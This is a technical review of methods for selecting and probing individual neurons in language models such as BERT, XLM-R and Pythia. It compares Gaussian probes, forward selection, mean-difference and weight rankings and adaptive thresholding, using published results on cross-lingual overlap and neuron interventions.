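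The prior may add to the overconfidence. In the version that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose, the formula for each class's covariance matrix divides by N + 1,540 instead of N, where N is the number of words in the class. With 1,000 words, the fitted variances are about 40% of those in the data, which exaggerates the differences between classes. A Gaussian fitted directly to 50 dimensions would divide by N + 104, so in this respect it does some harm to extract the probe from a Gaussian fitted to all the dimensions.

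The Gaussian probe looks better in its intended use, forward selection. It extracted slightly more information than the conditional Poisson probe from small selected sets, and far less only as the sets grew. It is a reasonable choice for a researcher who wants five or ten dimensions, unless the informative dimensions have unusual distributions.

### What the search loses without a refit

Training the probe only once cuts the search for English number from several hours to minutes or seconds. To measure what is lost by not retraining, Stańczak and colleagues also retrained a probe for each random set of dimensions, for six properties in six languages.

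| Probe | 10 dimensions | 50 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 250 dimensions | 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained for each set | 0.10 (58%) | 0.36 (75%) | 0.52 (80%) | 0.70 (89%) | 0.79 (93%) |
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 (55%) | 0.21 (65%) | 0.35 (72%) | 0.58 (83%) | 0.77 (90%) |
| Poisson | −0.10 (51%) | 0.11 (63%) | 0.28 (72%) | 0.57 (83%) | 0.73 (90%) |

At 50 dimensions, the usual target size for these searches, the conditional Poisson probe captured 0.21 of the 0.36 available to a retrained probe and lost ten percentage points of accuracy.

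The researcher can easily recover part of this loss by refitting the probe once on the final set. But refitting cannot help if the shared weights led the search to the wrong dimensions, and tests on random sets do not measure how often that happens.

Example B, with its four copies of c, an independent neuron b and the target y = c + 0.4b, shows how it can happen. Suppose that we train a shared linear regression on random sets, and that each neuron appears in a set with probability one half. A given copy then appears with an average of 1.5 of the other three copies, so its best weight w satisfies

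w × (1 + 1.5) = 1

which gives 0.4. This is a compromise between the weight of 1 that a copy needs alone and the 0.25 that it needs alongside the other three. The weight on b is also 0.4.

Forward selection with these weights correctly takes a copy first. Adding a second copy would then leave an error of 0.2c + 0.4b, with variance 0.20, while adding b would leave 0.6c, with variance 0.36. The search therefore adds the second copy, even though b and one copy would predict y exactly after a refit.

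| How the search scores a candidate | Weight on each copy | Weight on b | Order of additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit for each set | 1 in total, split between the copies | 0.4 | copy, b |
| Weights shared over random sets | 0.4 | 0.4 | copy, copy, b |
| Weights from the full layer | 0.25 | 0.4 | copy, copy, copy, b |

Weights trained on random sets do better than weights from the full layer, but both still select redundant neurons. A Gaussian probe behaves like the first row because it uses the covariances of the dimensions in each set to combine them. It can misjudge dimensions with unusual distributions, whereas the shared linear probe can misjudge correlated ones. One compromise would be to rank the candidates with shared weights and refit only for the best ten at each step, which would take 500 fits to choose 50 dimensions.

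### Newer models

The experiments above use models that are small and old by current standards. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) applied the latent-variable probe to other multilingual models of that period. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) applied the Poisson version to BLOOM, a family of multilingual text generators, at several points during training. The BLOOM models probed have 1,024 to 2,048 dimensions per layer. Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to choose 50 dimensions for each language and property, then measured how much the chosen dimensions overlapped between languages.

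Transfer also tended to work better between languages with more overlap. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on English and tested them on other languages, the correlation between overlap and performance ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the task and model size.

The overlap was often small. In the smallest model, two random sets of 50 dimensions would share about 5% of their members, and the average overlaps for case, mood and tense were 7%, 8% and 15%. If a layer contains near-copies of dimensions and the search picks among them by chance, the measured overlap will be too low even when two languages use the same group of dimensions.

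Researchers still use Gaussian probes on current models, though often on all the dimensions at once. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that if two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix S, logistic regression with unlimited data arrives at the direction

w = S⁻¹ × (difference between the class averages)

This suggests a decomposable substitute for the logistic probe. A researcher could estimate one matrix shared by all classes and derive from it the linear probe for any set of dimensions. This requires far fewer parameters than estimating a separate matrix for each class.

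Using a separate matrix for each class becomes harder as layers widen, because there are more numbers to estimate. At 4,096 dimensions, this means estimating about 8.4 million numbers per class, compared with 296,064 for BERT. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, shrink the matrices towards a simpler form because there are often fewer training examples than the 4,096 dimensions. They also trained simplified quadratic probes with logistic loss to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These reached 88.9% to 94.7% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a linear probe, so the curved boundary made little difference to classification.

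The Gaussian assumption may suit some parts of a current model better than others. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that the vectors entering a model's attention and feedforward layers are approximately Gaussian, with a few extreme outliers, while activations inside those layers have a sharper peak and heavier tails. This favours using the Gaussian probe on the vectors passed between layers rather than on neurons in the stricter sense of Gurnee and colleagues. Even in those vectors, activations that look Gaussian overall need not be Gaussian within each class.

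A full covariance matrix would be impractical for searching a whole model at once. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 feedforward activations, so a covariance matrix over all of them would have about 61 billion distinct entries. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) fitted a penalised logistic probe to all of these activations, using question sets of 2,000 examples each. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also used a penalised method, the lasso, on Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. The lasso selected neurons in many layers, with a high concentration in the last layer.

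*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026) found that linear probes can decode inflectional properties, such as number and tense, throughout modern language models. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of learned features, to Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They found that many languages often share the same features for number, gender and tense. Both results concern directions that can involve every dimension of a layer, so neither identifies an equivalent in newer models of the 35 dimensions found in BERT.

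## Whether different selection methods pick the same neurons in multilingual BERT

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the same Gaussian probe to choose neurons and to evaluate them. If one probe reaches 90% accuracy on its own 50 neurons and another reaches 85% on a different 50, the gap could come from better neurons or from a better probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated these two effects by testing every ranking of neurons with every probe.

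### Three rankings and two probes

They took word vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, in nine languages, for 13 attributes such as tense, gender and part of speech. Not every language has every attribute, which left 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they ranked the 768 neurons in three ways:

- The greedy Gaussian ranking lists neurons in the order in which forward selection with the Gaussian probe adds them.
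- The weight ranking trains one linear probe on all 768 neurons and sorts them by absolute weight, averaged over the labels.
- The mean-difference ranking, which they call Probeless, is the filter described earlier. If an attribute has more than two labels, the score adds up the gaps over all pairs.

Antverg and Belinkov use the weight ranking from Dalvi and colleagues, but they average the weights over labels. The original method gave each label an equal share of the places in the ranking. If one label had ten important neurons and another had two, each would get five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons would outrank five important ones. Averaging avoids this, and it gave better results in early tests.

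They also reversed each ranking to put the worst neurons first and added a random ranking, for seven in total. They trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the top k neurons of each ranking, for k up to 150. When two results use the same probe, any difference in accuracy must come from the neurons.

### When random neurons beat the best ones

In almost half of the combinations, both probes were more accurate with any of the three rankings than with random neurons, and least accurate with the reversed rankings. In the other half, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons, in one of two ways:

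- The Gaussian probe, beyond a certain number of neurons, was more accurate with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear probe was with its own ranking.
- The accuracy of the Gaussian probe stalled early or fell as the set grew, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The linear probe then did better with random neurons or a reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with its own ranking.

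Comparing each probe on its own neurons would have favoured the Gaussian ranking in the first case and the weight ranking in the second, but in both cases the better probe would have scored higher even with poorly chosen neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov attribute the first case to memorisation. They measured each probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task that gives every word a random but fixed label. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising each word's label. With enough neurons, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear probe in every combination. Memorising helps most with part of speech, because categories such as pronouns and determiners contain few words, and most part-of-speech combinations fell into the first group. In the second group, few or none of the informative neurons had a Gaussian distribution,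 so the Gaussian probe modelled them badly.

Random neurons can also do well because information in BERT is spread over many neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained linear classifiers to separate the words of one part of speech from an equal number of other words. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but 30 random neurons from BERT gave 81% and 100 gave 92%. The best ranking they tested gave 95% with 30 neurons and 98% with 100. Accuracy with 100 neurons is therefore a weak test of a selection method.

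### Small sets and large sets

Antverg and Belinkov compared the rankings by holding the probe fixed and running significance tests across all 156 combinations. The table shows the better of the two probe-based rankings, where every difference is significant at the 5% level.

| Neurons in the probe | Better ranking for the linear probe | Better ranking for the Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Greedy Gaussian | Greedy Gaussian |
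| 50 | Weight | Greedy Gaussian |
| 150 | Weight | Greedy Gaussian |

With ten neurons, the linear probe did better on those chosen by greedy search than on those it gave the largest weights. With 150 neurons, the linear probe using its own weight ranking did significantly better than every other combination of a probe and one of the three rankings. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the greedy ranking is best for small sets and the weight ranking for large ones. This holds for the linear probe, but the Gaussian probe did better with the greedy ranking at all three sizes. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than the other two.

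### Greediness or the Gaussian assumption

Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons why the greedy ranking loses its lead. First, the greedy search tries every individual neuron but considers a shrinking share of the possible sets as k grows, so it becomes more likely to miss the best one. Second, the search assumes a Gaussian distribution, which can make it miss informative neurons that are distributed differently.

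Their significance tests favour the second explanation. If greediness alone had filled the list with poor neurons, the list should have done badly with either probe, but it remained the better list for the Gaussian probe even at 150 neurons. The greedy search therefore seems to have missed neurons that are useful to a linear probe but not to a Gaussian one. This is not conclusive, because the search also avoids neurons that make the Gaussian probe worse, and that alone could keep its list the better one for that probe.

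Greediness is also an odd explanation for why the greedy ranking did worse than the weight ranking, which doesn't involve comparing sets at all. The weight ranking starts from the full layer and measures each neuron's contribution alongside all the others, which is a better guide to a set of 150 than to a set of 10. Path dependence of this kind, as in example A, could explain the linear probe's results, but not why the Gaussian probe did better with the greedy ranking throughout.

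The simulations by Hastie and colleagues are further evidence against greediness as the explanation, since forward selection predicted about as well as exact search. In the comparison by Stańczak and colleagues, the Gaussian probe fell behind on larger sets of neurons even though every probe used the same greedy search. That difference must come from the probes, although these scores again depend on both the quality of the probe and the quality of the neurons it selected.

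A direct test would run forward selection with a linear probe, refitted for each candidate set, and compare the result with the weight ranking. Antverg and Belinkov ruled this out because they put the number of fits at 768 factorial, the number of possible orderings. But forward selection needs only 104,025 fits to choose 150 of 768 neurons, or about 16 million for all 156 combinations. Running them all would take a lot of computation, but a researcher could run a handful. A test that needs less computation would keep the Gaussian score but drop the greedy search, ranking each neuron by how well a Gaussian probe does with that neuron alone.

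### Overlap within one language

Antverg and Belinkov also compared the neurons themselves, using the top 100 of each ranking. A neuron in one random list of 100 has a 100/768 chance of appearing in another, so two random lists share 13 neurons on average:

100 × 100/768 = 13.0

Three random lists would share 1.69 neurons on average. The three rankings shared more than that in all 156 combinations, so some neurons rank highly by every method. In most combinations, the weight and mean-difference rankings overlapped the most. Antverg and Belinkov find this natural, since both rank neurons by how well they separate the classes, while the greedy search adds whichever neuron most improves the Gaussian probe.

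Fan and colleagues found the same division when they compared six methods on the 768 neurons of a layer in single-language BERT. They averaged the overlap over the top 10 to 50 neurons for each part of speech. In one layer, the mean-difference ranking shared 66% of its neurons with a weight ranking from a probe with an elastic-net penalty, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. The greedy Gaussian ranking overlapped little with any other method, though more than expected by chance.

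Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign of quality, hypothesizing that neurons found by several methods carry more information. The greedy Gaussian ranking came last by that measure. But forward selection tends to skip near-copies, as in example B, while the mean-difference ranking keeps them. A method that skips near-copies will score lower in a vote among methods that keep them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can skew the vote. Low agreement does not imply a poor choice, since the first ten neurons chosen by the greedy search were also the best ten for a linear probe in Antverg and Belinkov's tests.

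### Overlap between languages

A multilingual model could use the same neurons to represent grammatical number in several languages. Antverg and Belinkov found that, with the mean-difference ranking, number in Spanish and number in French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons in layer 7, compared with the 13 expected by chance. The weight ranking gave less overlap between languages, and the greedy Gaussian ranking gave almost none.

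The mean-difference score is not divided by the neuron's spread, so a neuron with a wide range of activations can score highly for many attributes. This could inflate the overlap, but it cannot fully explain the results. If range alone decided the ranking, every pair of lists would overlap by more than chance, but some pairs in multilingual BERT overlapped by less. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, no pair did.

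*Same Neurons, Different Languages* measured the overlap on a larger scale, with 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. For each language and category, a greedy search chose 50 neurons from the last layer, scoring them with the latent-variable linear probe described earlier. On average, two languages shared about 20% of these neurons, or 10 of 50. Two random sets of 50 from the layer's 768 neurons would share 3.3 on average.

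Categories vary widely around the average. The table gives the share of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
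| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Across all 14 categories, about 14% of the pairs in multilingual BERT had significant overlap, and more than half of those were for number. Overlap was more common between related languages and between languages with more training text. It was usually lower for categories with many possible values, though number and person were exceptions.

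The greedy search in *Same Neurons, Different Languages* found neurons shared between languages, although the greedy Gaussian search of Antverg and Belinkov rarely did. This is more evidence that the Gaussian score, not greediness, led their search to pick different neurons for different languages. But the two studies differ in other ways, including the layers, the languages and the size of the sets. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* also never put forms of the same word in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising words. A probe that memorises may favour neurons that identify particular words, and those would differ between languages.

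The figures of 70 out of 100 and 10 out of 50 are therefore not directly comparable as estimates of how much grammar the languages share. The first comes from two closely related languages and a ranking that keeps near-copies of the same neuron. The second is an average over many languages from a greedy search, which may understate the overlap if it picks among near-copies by chance.

### Search order and scoring criterion

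A selection method has a scoring criterion, the quantity it measures for each neuron, and a search order, which determines what other neurons are in the probe during the measurement. The greedy Gaussian ranking and the weight ranking differ in both, so we cannot tell from their disagreement alone which matters more. Some comparisons by Fan and colleagues change only the criterion.

The first comparison is between two weight rankings. Both fit one linear probe to the whole layer and sort the neurons by absolute weight, but one uses a lasso penalty and the other a ridge penalty. The ridge ranking overlapped with any other ranking by at most 29%, even though the search was the same. One possible reason is that a ridge penalty splits weight between copies of a neuron, as in example B, while a lasso penalty can put all of it on one copy.

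The second comparison is between two filters, the mean-difference ranking and one that counts how often a neuron's highest activations coincide with words of the chosen class. At most 30% of the neurons they selected were the same.

Changing the criterion while keeping the search order fixed can therefore replace most of the chosen neurons. Neither comparison isolates the effect of search order.

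A newer study adds a case with a larger pool of neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for neurons that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. They took BERT's vector for the marker at the start of each text, from all 12 layers, which gave 9,216 neurons. For each of six text generators, they used 7,500 texts, half of them written by people, and selected neurons in two ways:

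- A logistic probe with a lasso penalty, fitted to all 9,216 neurons, kept those with non-zero weights.
- A filter scored each neuron alone by its AUC, the probability that its activation is higher for a random AI text than for a random human text. It kept neurons with a statistically significant AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3.

They report that the two methods chose largely different neurons, because the Jaccard overlap was only 0.05 to 0.19. This measure divides the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in either set:

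Jaccard = shared / (n₁ + n₂ − shared)

The overlap score is low whenever one set is much larger than the other, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. Solving the overlap formula for the number of shared neurons gives a clearer comparison. The last column is an estimate because the published sizes and overlaps are averages over 15 fits.

| Generator | Kept by the filter | Kept by the lasso probe | Jaccard | Shared (estimate) |
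|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | 0.13 | 64 |
| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | 0.10 | 15 |
| MPT-30B | 784 | 61 | 0.05 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B | 238 | 58 | 0.15 | 38 |
| LLaMA-2 | 308 | 64 | 0.14 | 45 |
| Cohere | 38 | 72 | 0.19 | 17 |

For four of the generators, most of the neurons that the lasso probe kept had also passed the filter. The main difference was that the filter kept hundreds more, probably because it does not discard near-copies. For GPT-2, the two methods kept the same number of neurons but shared fewer than one in five.

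Repeating the lasso selection on different subsets of the same texts gave a Jaccard overlap of 0.67 to 0.76, so two runs shared roughly 80% to 86% of their neurons. Sampling noise therefore accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between the two methods. Selections from independent samples would probably agree less, because any two of these subsets shared at least about three quarters of their texts.

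### Changing the chosen neurons

A probe can find information in neurons that the model doesn't use. To look for neurons that the model does use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons partway through BERT's computation and observed which word it then predicted. They wanted only the chosen attribute to change, so when they changed tense, "sleeps" should become "slept", not "sleep" or an unrelated word. They measured the share of predictions that had the right dictionary form but the wrong value for the attribute. To classify the predictions, they used a tool that analyses word forms, which limited the test to English, Spanish and French.

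Setting neurons to zero did little. They could usually zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, before the error rate rose, and the choice of ranking made no clear difference. Moving the neurons towards another label worked much better:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for the new label − average for the old label)

The factor α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked neuron in the set. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 neurons of the mean-difference ranking changed only the gender in 37% of predictions, with a total error rate of 49%. Zeroing the same 50 neurons gave 0% and 1%, respectively.

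They increased the number of neurons until the share of intended changes stopped rising. In multilingual BERT, they tested eight pairs of language and attribute at three layers, for 24 cases. The mean-difference ranking reached the highest share in 19, the weight ranking in 5, and the greedy Gaussian ranking in none. The mean-difference ranking also usually needed fewer neurons. In XLM-R, the mean-difference ranking was ahead in 11 cases and the weight ranking in 8, and the two tied in 5.

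Antverg and Belinkov's intervention favors the mean-difference ranking, which they conclude tends to select neurons that the model uses. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the gap between its label averages, and the ranking sorts neurons by the same gap. For an attribute with two labels, no other choice of k neurons would move the activations further in total. The ranking also caused more unintended errors, as a larger movement would. The weight ranking may benefit too, since it shares more neurons with the mean-difference ranking than the greedy ranking does. A fairer test would adjust α so that every ranking moved the activations by the same total amount.

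The intervention may also change activations too much. If the first-ranked neuron averages 0.2 for masculine words and 0.5 for feminine words, the intervention adds 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 to a masculine word's activation. This may push the activation far outside the neuron's normal range, so BERT's response may not show how it uses the neuron on ordinary text.

Blicharz and Grunwald avoided such extreme values by copying activations from real texts. They took the 53 to 92 neurons chosen by the lasso probe and replaced a human text's activations in them with those from an AI text of the same genre. A separate probe on all 9,216 neurons then switched to classifying the text as AI-written in 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, depending on the generator, which was 10 to 16 times as often as when they replaced the same number of random neurons. Copying activations from human to AI texts changed 0.7% to 5.7% of the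 classifications.

These tests changed stored activations and then ran only the probe, so they measure what the probe relies on. They are not evidence that BERT uses the neurons for its own predictions, which Antverg and Belinkov tried to test.

Blicharz and Grunwald also replaced the chosen neurons with their averages, which removes their information. The probe on all the neurons lost at most 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for five of the six generators, and 1.06 points for Cohere. Yet a new probe trained only on the 45 to 62 neurons that the lasso most consistently selected reached 87% to 97% accuracy. A small set can therefore be enough to detect AI text, even though the other 9,000 or so neurons can largely make up for its loss.

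## Adaptive thresholding in the Pythia language models

Gurnee and colleagues pruned probe inputs in rounds, refitting a logistic probe after each cut. They did this in the seven Pythia models, whose layers have between 2,048 and 16,384 neurons. The BERT experiments involved no repeated pruning, since the weight ranking came from a single probe on the full layer and the greedy ranking started from an empty set.

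### The algorithm

For one feature in one layer, adaptive thresholding works as follows.

1. Rank the layer's neurons by mean difference and keep the top 1,024.
2. Fit a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty to these neurons. Weight the examples so that both classes count equally. If a fifth of the examples have the feature, each of them counts four times as much as an example without it.
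3. Rank the neurons by the absolute size of their weights and keep the top k₁.
4. Refit the probe on those neurons, keep the k₂ with the largest weights, and continue along a shrinking schedule k₁ > k₂ > k₃ and so on.
5. At each size of interest, score the refitted probe on held-out data.

The paper requires only that each size be smaller than the one before. It doesn't give the schedule or the strength of the penalties, and says only that Gurnee and colleagues tuned their settings on a small subset of features and models and reused the best ones everywhere else. Anyone repeating the procedure has to look for these values in the released code or choose new ones. Different schedules can keep different neurons, as example B showed.

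Adaptive thresholding needs few fits under any reasonable schedule. Halving the number of neurons from 1,024 to one takes 11 fits. Forward selection of 256 neurons from the same 1,024 would take 229,504.

### The elastic-net penalty

An elastic net adds both the lasso and the ridge penalty to the probe's loss:

penalty = λ₁ × (sum of |w|) + (λ₂ / 2) × (sum of w²)

The lasso part sets weights that contribute little to zero, and the ridge part divides weight between near-copies.

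For a linear regression on m identical neurons, each with a variance of 1 and a covariance of r with the target, the weights have a simple formula if the other neurons are independent of them:

weight of each copy = (r − λ₁) / (m + λ₂), or 0 if r is below λ₁

Example B has four copies of c, for which r is 1, and a neuron b, for which r is 0.4. With both penalties set to 0.1, the first fit gives each copy a weight of 0.22 and b a weight of 0.27, so pruning drops a copy first. The weights of the other three copies rise to 0.29, so pruning drops b next and leaves three copies of one neuron. With only a small ridge penalty, b outlasted two copies. It is dropped earlier here because the lasso penalty subtracts 0.1 from each covariance, which is a larger share of 0.4 than of 1. The penalty settings can therefore change which neurons survive, even with the same schedule.

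### Putting neurons on a common scale

Both the penalties and the ranking depend on the units of the activations. Neurons with small activations need larger weights, which moves them up the ranking. But a weight ten times larger has ten times the lasso penalty and a hundred times the ridge penalty, so the fit shrinks it more. These two distortions work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel.

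Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation removes both. The paper's account of adaptive thresholding doesn't include this step, but later studies do rescale. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, standardise every neuron before fitting a probe. The probe in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) uses activations divided by ten times their standard deviation. This also makes the neurons comparable, but it leaves each with a standard deviation of 0.1, so all the weights must be ten times larger, which makes any given lasso penalty effectively ten times stronger.

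### Neurons that the first filter loses

The filter exists to save time, since some of the other methods that Gurnee and colleagues tested are slow on layers of more than 10,000 neurons. It keeps half of a layer in Pythia-70M, the smallest model, but only a sixteenth in Pythia-6.9B, the largest. A neuron that fails the filter never enters a probe, and no later step can bring it back. Three sorts of useful neuron are at risk:

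- **Neurons with a small range.** Suppose that one neuron averages 2.0 on French text and 1.5 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2, while another averages 0.1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The second separates French far better, but its gap is five times smaller.
- **Neurons that cover part of the feature.** Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for the names of different types of athlete. If a neuron has an activation of 1 for hockey players and 0 for everyone else, and a fifth of the athletes play hockey, its gap for "athlete" is only 0.2. Five such neurons could together detect every athlete in the data, yet each would rank below a mediocre neuron with a gap of 0.3.
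- **Neurons that help only in combination.** In the earlier tense example, the second dimension had the same average in both classes, so its gap was zero. Adding it still raised the accuracy of the probe from 69% to 80%.

### The sweep from 256 neurons to one

Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their fourteen datasets cover 157 yes-or-no features, including the language of a text, the programming language of a source file, parts of speech, LaTeX markup, and facts about people such as their occupation. Eleven of the datasets have about three to eight negative examples for every positive one, and the other three have equal numbers of each. The negative examples determine what a probe can learn. For the compound "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 passages that end with the whole phrase and 8,000 that end with only one of its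 two words in the right place, so that a neuron responding to "social" or "security" alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" uses adaptive thresholding to train probes for every feature, with the number of neurons k decreasing from 256 to one. A single pass through these values produces all of the probes, which is the method's main advantage over exact search. The paper then plots F1 against k for each model size. If F1 is high at a small k, the model represents the feature sparsely.

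Representations became sparser on average as the models grew, but not for every feature. Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons, but parts of speech and compound words took about the same number at every size. The smallest models had the sparsest representations of some of the simplest text features. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn rarer features, so some features get their own neuron only once a model reaches a certain size. They also suggest that larger models can split a feature between several more specific neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting.

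Two details of the method could bias this comparison. The filter discards a larger share of the neurons in larger models, which could make them look worse. For each model, Gurnee and colleagues report the highest held-out F1 over all the layers. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers and Pythia-70M has 6, so the larger model has more chances to score high by luck. With thousands of examples per feature, neither effect is likely to be large.

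If one neuron detects a feature badly but three detect it well, the model may be storing many features in overlapping sets of neurons, which is called superposition. This seems to be the case for "social security". Three neurons in an early layer of Pythia-1B each respond to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination examined. A probe would also improve with more neurons if its label were a combination of simpler features. For example, a probe for living female football players might need three neurons because the model has one for being alive, one for being female and one for playing football.

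To test whether the model relies on the single neurons they found, Gurnee and colleagues set some of them to zero and measured the model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Zeroing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in Pythia-70M and 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B. So even a neuron that detects French almost perfectly may have little effect on a large model's predictions.

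### F1 and runtime for six selection methods

Gurnee and colleagues compared their selection methods at k from 1 to 8. The table gives the held-out F1 of a logistic probe trained on the neurons each method selected, averaged over models and features, using only the best layer for each model-feature pair. A probe that always predicted "yes" would score 0.33 on a feature present in a fifth of the examples.

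| Method | F1, 1 neuron | F1, 3 neurons | F1, 8 neurons | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.26 seconds |
| Mean-difference ranking | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.29 seconds |
| F-statistic ranking | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.30 seconds |
| Lasso-penalised logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 seconds |
| Mutual-information ranking | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 seconds |
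| Exact selection | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 seconds |

The F-statistic divides the variation between the classes by the variation within them, so it doesn't favour neurons with a wide range of activations. It did no better than the raw mean difference, which suggests that differences of scale seldom matter for choosing a few neurons. But both methods ranked only the 1,024 neurons that had already passed the mean-difference filter, so the table can't show how often that filter removed a good neuron because its activations were small.

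The lasso probe is the worst of the five informed methods when selecting one neuron and the best when selecting eight. In BERT, Antverg and Belinkov's weight ranking improved in the same way as more neurons were selected. A neuron's weight in a probe on many neurons reflects what it adds to the others, which is a poor guide to how well it does alone.

Exact selection was not the best method at either end of the table, even though it can prove that its answer is optimal. There are several reasons for this:

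- It searched only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, because a larger pool would have taken too long. There are about 537 million ways to choose 8 neurons from 50, but about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose them from 1,024.
- Gurnee and colleagues stopped each search after 60 seconds, and the searches often reached this limit, especially at larger k.
- The solver minimised the training loss of a support vector machine, not held-out F1, and it often needed a strong ridge penalty to finish quickly. A set can be optimal under that penalty and not under a weaker one.

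The comparison is therefore between a thorough search of a small pool and quick searches of a larger one. It doesn't show how much F1 a complete exact search would gain.

The differences in runtime matter more over the whole study. The seven models have 146 layers in total, so probing 157 features in every layer means about 23,000 searches for one value of k. If the searches ran one after another at the average runtimes in the table, mean-difference ranking would take under two hours and exact selection about two weeks. Exact selection would raise the average F1 for eight neurons from 0.890 to 0.902.

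### The missing rows

The table has no row for forward selection or for adaptive thresholding, the method used for the whole sweep. Gurnee and colleagues write that refitting on a shrinking set leads to better selection, but they give no F1 scores or runtimes to support this.

The closest entry is the lasso probe, which also fits 1,024 neurons and ranks them by weight, but cuts to k in one step with no refits in between. Adaptive thresholding would probably score about the same for eight neurons and might do better for one, since its last few rankings come from probes on only a few neurons. If fitting time is proportional to the number of neurons, adaptive thresholding with halving from 1,024 takes about twice as long as one fit on all 1,024, or roughly 16 seconds.

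Forward selection of eight neurons from 1,024 candidates needs 8,164 fits. Choosing neurons at random takes no time, so the 0.26 seconds in the random-neuron row is a rough upper limit for one small fit. At that rate, forward selection would take up to 35 minutes per layer and feature, forty times as long as exact selection with its 60-second limit. Fitting many candidates at once could shorten this considerably, but the running time probably explains why Gurnee and colleagues left forward selection out.

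### Which method to use

Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean-difference ranking for experiments that must be extremely fast or cover a very large number of cases. They recommend adaptive thresholding for sweeping over many values of k when speed matters less, and exact selection when a researcher needs a formal guarantee and has enough compute. They also suggest combining the methods, using a fast filter to find promising neurons and layers and then an exact search to improve and verify the result.

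The table supports the advice on mean difference, which comes within 0.016 of the best F1 at every size shown. The advice on adaptive thresholding is based on convenience, since the method's accuracy relative to the others is unknown.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend "iterative pruning" to find redundant neurons, which a search for the smallest good set tends to leave out. They don't spell out the steps, but here the phrase seems to mean removing the neurons already found and searching again among the rest. Adaptive thresholding instead removes the neurons that seem least useful.

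### Features that needed about 1,024 neurons

For some features, no sparse probe worked well. Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for falsehood using a dataset of true and false statements of fact, but small probes did badly. Accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe was detecting something like surprise at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

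The figure of 1,024 may partly reflect the method, because the first filter lets through only 1,024 neurons. A probe of that size uses all of them, and accuracy might have continued to rise with more.

Particular prefixes and suffixes also had no sparse representation, although a probe on many neurons detected them fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues think a model gains little from dedicating neurons to them, because the first layer's input already contains information about a token's prefix or suffix.

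### Pruning probes in newer models

Several studies from 2026 prune the inputs of a probe, but they make one cut instead of several with refits between them.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a value probe, a small neural network that predicts from a model's hidden state how much reward its answer will earn, before the model starts answering. The procedure adds up the absolute weights that connect each input dimension to the probe's first hidden layer, removes the dimensions with the smallest totals, and measures the pruned probe's AUC at a range of pruning ratios. Every cut uses the weights of the same trained probe, so a stable AUC indicates that the probe relies on few of its inputs. The procedure doesn't identify the best set of inputs of a given size.

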